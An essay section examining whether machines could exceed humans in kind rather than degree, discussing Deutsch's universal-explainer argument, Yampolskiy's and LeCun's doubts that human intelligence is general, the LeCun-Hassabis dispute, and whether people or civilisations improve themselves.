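### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch accepts the first and third claims but rejects the second. He made his case in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) and expanded on it in *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel. It goes roughly like this:

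1. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can run any program that another computer can run. The human brain is such a computer.
2. The only limits on what a brain can run are speed and memory. Technology can extend both, as writing and tallying have done for thousands of years.
3. To understand something is to have an explanation of it. Thinkers create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and there is no fundamentally different way to do it.
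4. People can do this, so with enough time and memory they can understand anything that any mind can.
5. A machine that could create explanations would therefore be a person, and no machine could be superior to people except in speed and memory.

Deutsch says that a machine counts as a person only if the ideas it considers, and its methods, criteria and objectives, are its own. Getting better at reaching a goal that someone has given it is not enough. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". His standard is very close to the self-improving level, so a machine that reached that level would probably be a person by his standard, and he thinks that such machines should have full human rights.

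He also thought that developers would never create such a machine by setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. That looks less certain now that models trained this way have solved open mathematical problems. People chose at least some of those problems, so the results don't refute him, but the models have created more new knowledge than you would expect from his account.

Patel challenged Deutsch's view of animals by citing a cat that jumps onto a door handle to open the door, without having seen another cat do it. The cat seems to have made a guess and tested it. Deutsch replied that a cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for dealing with new surroundings, and that the program that gets it onto a branch could also get it onto a handle. He argued that creativity isn't involved when the same program would make another animal do the same thing in the same circumstances.

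This reply risks explaining away anything an animal does. In 1953, a young macaque called Imo, on the Japanese island of Koshima, began washing the sand off sweet potatoes. Other macaques there had not done this before, but many later took it up. If a genetic program explains Imo's behaviour too, it's hard to see what an animal could do to show creativity, except tell a story.

Deutsch's account of imitation has a similar weakness. He says that nobody can imitate complex new behaviour without understanding what its parts are for. But *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* points out that people also copy actions whose purpose is unclear or that may be unnecessary. Cooks can follow a family recipe for years without knowing why they rest the dough.

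### Minds that people could not follow

Deutsch told Patel that the astronomer Martin Rees disagrees with him about the third claim. Rees thinks that just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics but people can, extraterrestrials might understand something that people can't, however much hardware people add to their brains. Deutsch answers that any special part of a brain works by sending signals and changing chemical levels. An artificial device could compute which signals to send, so people could add whatever part they lacked.

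The problem with this answer is that it also applies to apes. Deutsch guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect. In his view, then, people differ from apes mainly in their software. A machine's software might likewise be as far beyond a person's as a person's is beyond an ape's, and the person could run it only after someone rewired their brain.

The argument therefore depends on its third step, that there is no better way to understand things than guessing and criticising. Nobody has proved this. The first step cannot make up for the missing proof, because the man in Searle's Chinese room could run a program without understanding what it was about.

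People who expect incomprehensible minds can't give an example of an idea that no human could understand. The best evidence that such ideas exist would be a machine that kept making correct predictions from a theory it could never teach to anyone, although people might fail to learn the theory just because it was very long.

Suppose a machine wrote an explanation of ten million pages, each of which a good mathematician could follow. At 50 pages a day, she would need about 550 years to read it. Deutsch considers this only a shortage of speed and memory, which technology could fix. Alternatively, 550 mathematicians could divide the pages and finish in a year, but none of them would understand the whole explanation.

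Speed alone could also matter a great deal. *How Smart Are Humans?* argues that if language accounts for most of the gap between humans and animals, AI may not get a second boost of that size, and people might end up with "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". One reader replied that a genius running 10,000 times faster, on 10,000 times as many processors, would be a god for practical purposes. At that speed, it would do a century of thinking in less than four days. If the extra processors ran 10,000 copies, together they would do a million years of thinking in that time.

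That would be a difference of degree by the definition above, so the third claim would survive. This might not be much comfort, though, because Patel doubts that people could easily expand their brains to keep up. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, expects a person who merged with an advanced machine to become a useless bottleneck.

### Is human intelligence general?

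In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) rejects the third claim for a different reason. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By this definition, people aren't general if a machine can learn even one thing that no person can. His examples of such things include working out a password from the sound of typing and predicting whether someone smokes from an image of their retina.

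He also quotes a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts one of a baby's optic nerves and inserts a device that shuffles the signals from its roughly one million fibres, always in the same way. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well with that eye as other people do. A learning system that didn't expect neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the picture would have no such difficulty.

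A person with a computer could unscramble the signals. Neighbouring points in a picture are usually similar in brightness, so she could reconstruct the picture by finding which fibres tend to be active together. She would understand the scrambled image without being able to see with it. Yampolskiy excludes this kind of help because he is asking what people can learn without computers. He and Deutsch could both be right, since Yampolskiy's examples are about skills and Deutsch's claim is about explanations.

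If a skill that people can't learn is enough for a difference in kind, the third claim was false long before computers existed. Bats navigate by echolocation far better than people could, and Yampolskiy himself says that some animals can do things that humans can't. A self-improving machine would then be one more counterexample to it.

LeCun's own version of the argument led to a public dispute with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun made the remark on a podcast. He said human intelligence is highly specialised and people only have the illusion of being general. They are bad at chess, for example, he argued, because they don't have enough memory to search through many moves.

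Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain could, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

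LeCun and three colleagues responded in February with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people, with the memory, time and attention they have, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that what a brain could do with unlimited resources is irrelevant. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

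LeCun thinks machines can't be completely general either, and cites the "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose, for example, that you see two digits, each 0 or 1, and have to predict a third. There are eight possible sequences, and whichever two digits you see, one sequence continues with 0 and another with 1. Averaged over all eight, every method of prediction is right half the time.

Yampolskiy thinks an AI could avoid the limit set by the no free lunch theorem by choosing among many algorithms. But a rule for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too. The theorem matters less than it seems to, however, because it counts every possible problem equally, including those that are pure noise. The real world has patterns, and a mind that is good at finding them can be better than another at almost everything people care about.

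Hassabis and LeCun therefore disagree mainly about whether "general" should describe what a mind could learn with unlimited resources or what it can learn in practice. Neither defends the second claim. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in every domain. Hassabis is trying to build such machines, although he said in January that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

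### Do humans improve themselves?

No individual person has reached the self-improving level. People choose their own problems, which is where AI agents are weakest, but they can't rewrite the design of their own brains. Learning to read changes people's brains, but they don't control how the changes happen. They learn within a fixed design, as AlphaZero did. They can also keep notes, write checklists and use calculators, which is like an agent editing the software around a model that stays the same.

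Civilisations have done much more. The switch from Roman numerals to decimal notation let an ordinary child do sums that used to need an expert. Some improvements led to others. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* describes how attempts to understand steam engines produced the science of thermodynamics between the 1820s and the 1860s. By the 1880s, science was coming before the technology, and Heinrich Hertz used James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism to send and receive radio waves.

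Human brains changed very little while this was happening. Deutsch thinks our ancestors could think creatively for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing in that time. He blames cultures that trained children never to deviate from tradition. There is little direct evidence of how prehistoric people raised their children, and small populations and the lack of writing might explain the slow progress just as well. But if he is right that our ancestors had the ability, a mind can be capable of improving its methods and still not do so for a very long time, and the same could be true of a machine.

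Whether humans meet the third level therefore depends on what you count as one unit.

| Unit | Changes its own design? | Chooses its own problems? | At the self-improving level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | No | Yes | No |
| A civilisation | Its methods and institutions, but hardly its brains | Yes | Only if methods count as a program |
| One current AI agent | Sometimes its scaffold | Rarely | No |
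| An AI company, with its staff and agents | Yes, by training new models | Yes, mostly through its staff | Not in every domain, and not without people |

Comparisons between people and machines also depend on whether the machine is measured against one person or all of humanity. Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that an agent that combined all existing AI abilities would outperform any single person on average across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. It is hardly fair to compare one person with a system that thousands of engineers built and that learned from the writing of millions of people. But it is just as misleading to credit each person with humanity's achievements, since very few people could build a radio from scratch.

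LeCun expects people to stay in charge. He told Manyika that for a long time AI systems will work like a staff of research assistants, with people telling them what to work on, even if the assistants are better at solving problems. As long as that is true, the self-improving system includes people as well as machines.

Human exceptionalism might not last if people owe their success mainly to sharing knowledge, because machines could be much better at sharing it. A reader of *How Smart Are Humans?* points out that it is hard to train a student to the level of an exceptional teacher, whereas a computer could copy the teacher's mind. A large group of machines could then build up knowledge much faster than people do, and improve its methods as it went along. The group might reach the self-improving level even if no machine in it was more intelligent than a person.
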